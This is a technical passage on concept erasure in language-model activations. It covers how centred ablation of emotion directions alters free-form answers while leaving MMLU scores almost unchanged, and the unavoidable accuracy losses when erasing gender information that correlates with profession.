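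Even a well-centred edit at the last layer may not change behaviour much. Dang and Ngo applied their method to four emotions (happy, sad, angry and afraid) in eight models. The directions affected the words one would expect, such as "joyful" and "delighted" for happiness. Within each model, centring prevented the most changes to unrelated answers for the emotions whose directions overlapped most with the average. But at normal strength, the edit moved a judge's rating of the emotion by only 2.9 points on average. At three times that strength, centred ablation removed 60% of the emotion's words and lowered the rating by 19 points, but also rewrote 53% to 62% of unrelated answers.

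For anger, the affected tokens were mostly closing quotation marks, because the angry training texts contained shouted dialogue. After the edit, the model expressed the anger in narration instead. An emotion runs through a whole text, so changing the scores of a few tokens leaves the model many other ways to express it. A quick check of the most likely next token predicts this without generating any text, since centred ablation changed that token for only 5% to 15% of the emotional activations.

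Multiple-choice tests can miss this kind of damage. One edit to Gemma-2-2B changed 88% of its free-form answers to ordinary prompts, yet none of the edits changed any model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by more than 0.7 points. A multiple-choice score depends only on which of four letters ranks highest, so the model's free-form answers can change a great deal without affecting it.

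### When profession predicts gender

Some losses would occur with any eraser, because the task and the concept are correlated in the data. Suppose profession and gender are each coded as 1 or −1, with both values equally common, and have a correlation of ρ. Profession can then be split into two uncorrelated parts:

Y = ρZ + e.

The remainder e has variance 1 − ρ². A score that has zero covariance with gender can covary with profession only through e, so it can explain at most 1 − ρ² of the variance in profession.

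This limit also applies to SPLINCE, even though SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the task exactly. In the earlier example, both LEACE and SPLINCE keep a multiple of Y − 0.6Z, whose correlation with profession is 0.8. SPLINCE restores the covariance by using a larger multiple, which helps a frozen or penalised reader but adds no information.

Full independence reduces accuracy more. If 80% of men but only 20% of women are surgeons, predictions that are independent of gender must label the same share q of each group as surgeons. When q is between 20% and 80%, at least 80% − q of the men and q − 20% of the women get the wrong label. The average of these two error rates is 30% for any q in that range, and the average error is higher outside it, so accuracy can't exceed 70%. The next table gives both limits for activations that originally reveal profession perfectly.

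| People in the profession typical of their gender | Correlation | Variance in profession that a linearly guarded score can explain | Best accuracy if predictions are independent of gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 96% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 64% | 70% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% | 60% |
| 95% | 0.9 | 19% | 55% |

A method that makes its predictions independent of gender but loses 30 points of accuracy in the 80% case may therefore be doing as well as possible, whereas the same loss with balanced data would come from a flaw in the method. Some loss is probably also unavoidable for the correlated facial attributes on which MANCE++ performed poorly, such as "male" and lipstick.

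Whether the loss is acceptable depends on where the correlation comes from. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) warn that when existing methods remove a concept that is only spuriously correlated with the task, they also remove part of the wanted features. If the correlation exists only in the sample, fitting the eraser on balanced data avoids the problem. In the example with surgeons and nurses, a balanced sample would have as many men as women in each profession. Only the second coordinate would then covary with gender, so LEACE would turn (Y, Z) into (Y, 0). This edit keeps profession intact and has a mean squared size of 1 instead of 1.36.

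The edited activations would still reveal gender in the original population, though. A linear probe could predict "man" for every surgeon and "woman" for every nurse and be right 80% of the time, which is a leakage of 30 points. That leakage is acceptable if the goal is to stop a classifier from using gender beyond what profession implies, but keeping gender secret requires giving up some of the information about profession.
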